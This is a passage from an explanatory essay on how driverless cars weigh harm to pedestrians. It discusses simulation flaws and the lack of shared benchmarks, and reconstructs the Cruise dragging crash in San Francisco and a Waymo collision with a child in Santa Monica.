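Researchers could instead count events that happen more often, such as traffic violations or passes that leave a pedestrian too little room. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymos. The passes continued after the company updated the software of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, so it was clear within weeks that the update had not solved the problem. But a count of violations doesn't measure how much danger each person faces. To judge a weight by passing distance, researchers would first have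 to show how many injuries an extra half metre prevents.

### Simulated people

Simulators can test a car over billions of miles, but the simulated people may not behave like real ones. When a simulator replays recorded traffic, nobody reacts to the tested car. Suppose a pedestrian crossed in the recording because the original car slowed for her. She will cross again even if the tested car speeds up, so the simulation may end in a collision that a real pedestrian would have avoided by waiting.

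The opposite error makes yielding to pedestrians look useless. If the pedestrian in the recording waited for the car to pass, she still waits in the test even when the tested car stops for her. The car loses time without helping anyone, so a lower weight on pedestrians scores better.

Simulations in which pedestrians react to the car avoid these errors, as long as the simulated pedestrians react the way people do. Some reactions would also appear only after years of robotaxi use, such as people learning to step out in front of the cars, so recordings made before robotaxis arrived can't include them.

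Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence of competence, but it doesn't test a moral weighting of harm to pedestrians against harm to passengers, because avoiding a crash is usually better for everyone. The weighting might matter in the remaining 18 per cent, where the car could still affect who got hurt and how badly.

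### No common test

Even in simulation, researchers lack an agreed way to score how a car distributes risk. Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams working on ethical reinforcement learning rarely used each other's test settings. The teams mostly compared their systems with ones that had no ethical component, rather than with ones based on a rival ethical theory. These comparisons can show that an ethics term has an effect, but not that it works better than another term.

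The only type of test in common use involved sharing resources fairly, such as food in a foraging game or water among several communities. Only two papers used simulations that the reviewers considered moderately sophisticated, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. The reviewers warned of "anecdotal ethics", in which developers base methods on their own moral judgements, and called benchmarking an open problem.

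Driving studies published after that review made better comparisons, because Li and Okhrin tested their design against a selfish car, as did *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. But the two studies used different traffic and harm models, so nobody can tell from the published scores which design protects pedestrians better. A common test would have to use the same traffic and harm model for every design, and report the risk to pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and people in other vehicles separately. The harm model should be one that the cars were not trained on, because a car could otherwise score well by exploiting errors in the model it had learned from.

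### The San Francisco dragging

Because there have been so few serious crashes, individual investigations are the best available evidence of what goes wrong. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman reconstructed the Cruise crash from the reports of an external inquiry that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane. The times in this summary of his account count back from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

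| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan meet, but it doesn't consider that they might collide |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| 2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her |
| 0.78 | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer |
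| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |

If the robotaxi had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, it would have avoided the pedestrian. Cruise told NHTSA that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". By Koopman's account, it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

The car was empty, so no weight on passengers could have mattered. A higher weight on pedestrians would probably not have helped in the last few seconds either, because the weight multiplies the software's estimate of the risk, and the software had failed to recognise the risk. Suppose it estimated the chance of hitting her at 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 2. The weight would have to be 5,000 times larger to make up for the error, and a car with that weight could hardly drive past anyone on a pavement.

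The software had a better opportunity earlier, when she was crossing the robotaxi's own lane. Instead, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A car that gave this rule strict priority over speed would have slowed regardless of the prediction, and so would have had more time to react when the Nissan hit her. NHTSA was also investigating Cruise cars' behavior near pedestrians, after finding two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

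After the impact, the car stopped with the woman underneath it. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later, dragging her some 20 feet. The decision to pull over does involve a weight. If moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. There was good reason to think someone might be there, since the car had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier and her legs were visible to one of its cameras. But the software didn't account for that possibility when it decided to pull over, so the weight couldn't affect the decision.

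Cruise updated the collision detection and reported that the updated car would have stayed where it was. Koopman thinks the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again.

A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a similar sequence of events. Police said a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's current figures cover a period that ended before the crash.

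### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a queue outside the school and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, but the area near its right headlight hit her. She had minor injuries.

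Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, by its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. By Li and Okhrin's injury formula, the chance of a serious injury is about 3.4 per cent at 14 mph and 1.8 per cent at 6 mph. On these figures, the car reacted well once it detected her.

The car was again empty, so its software had no passenger to weigh against the girl. But a weight on delay could have mattered before she appeared, because it affects how fast a car drives past a queue outside a school. With steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to at most 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. Driving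 the last 100 feet at 15 mph instead of 17 would have taken about half a second longer.

This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and assumes that the girl would have moved the same way. It suggests that a slightly higher weight on pedestrian risk, or a lower one on delay, might have prevented the collision, provided the car's predictor assigned some probability to a child running out from the queue. If the predictor covered only people the car had already detected, no change to the weights would have slowed the car.

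NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB had not determined the cause by early September 2026. Investigators could judge the car's caution more precisely if they knew what speeds the software had considered on that street and what risk it had assigned to each. They could then tell whether it had assigned almost no risk to 17 mph, which would be a fault in the prediction, or had predicted the risk but kept its speed to save time, which would be a fault in the weights.
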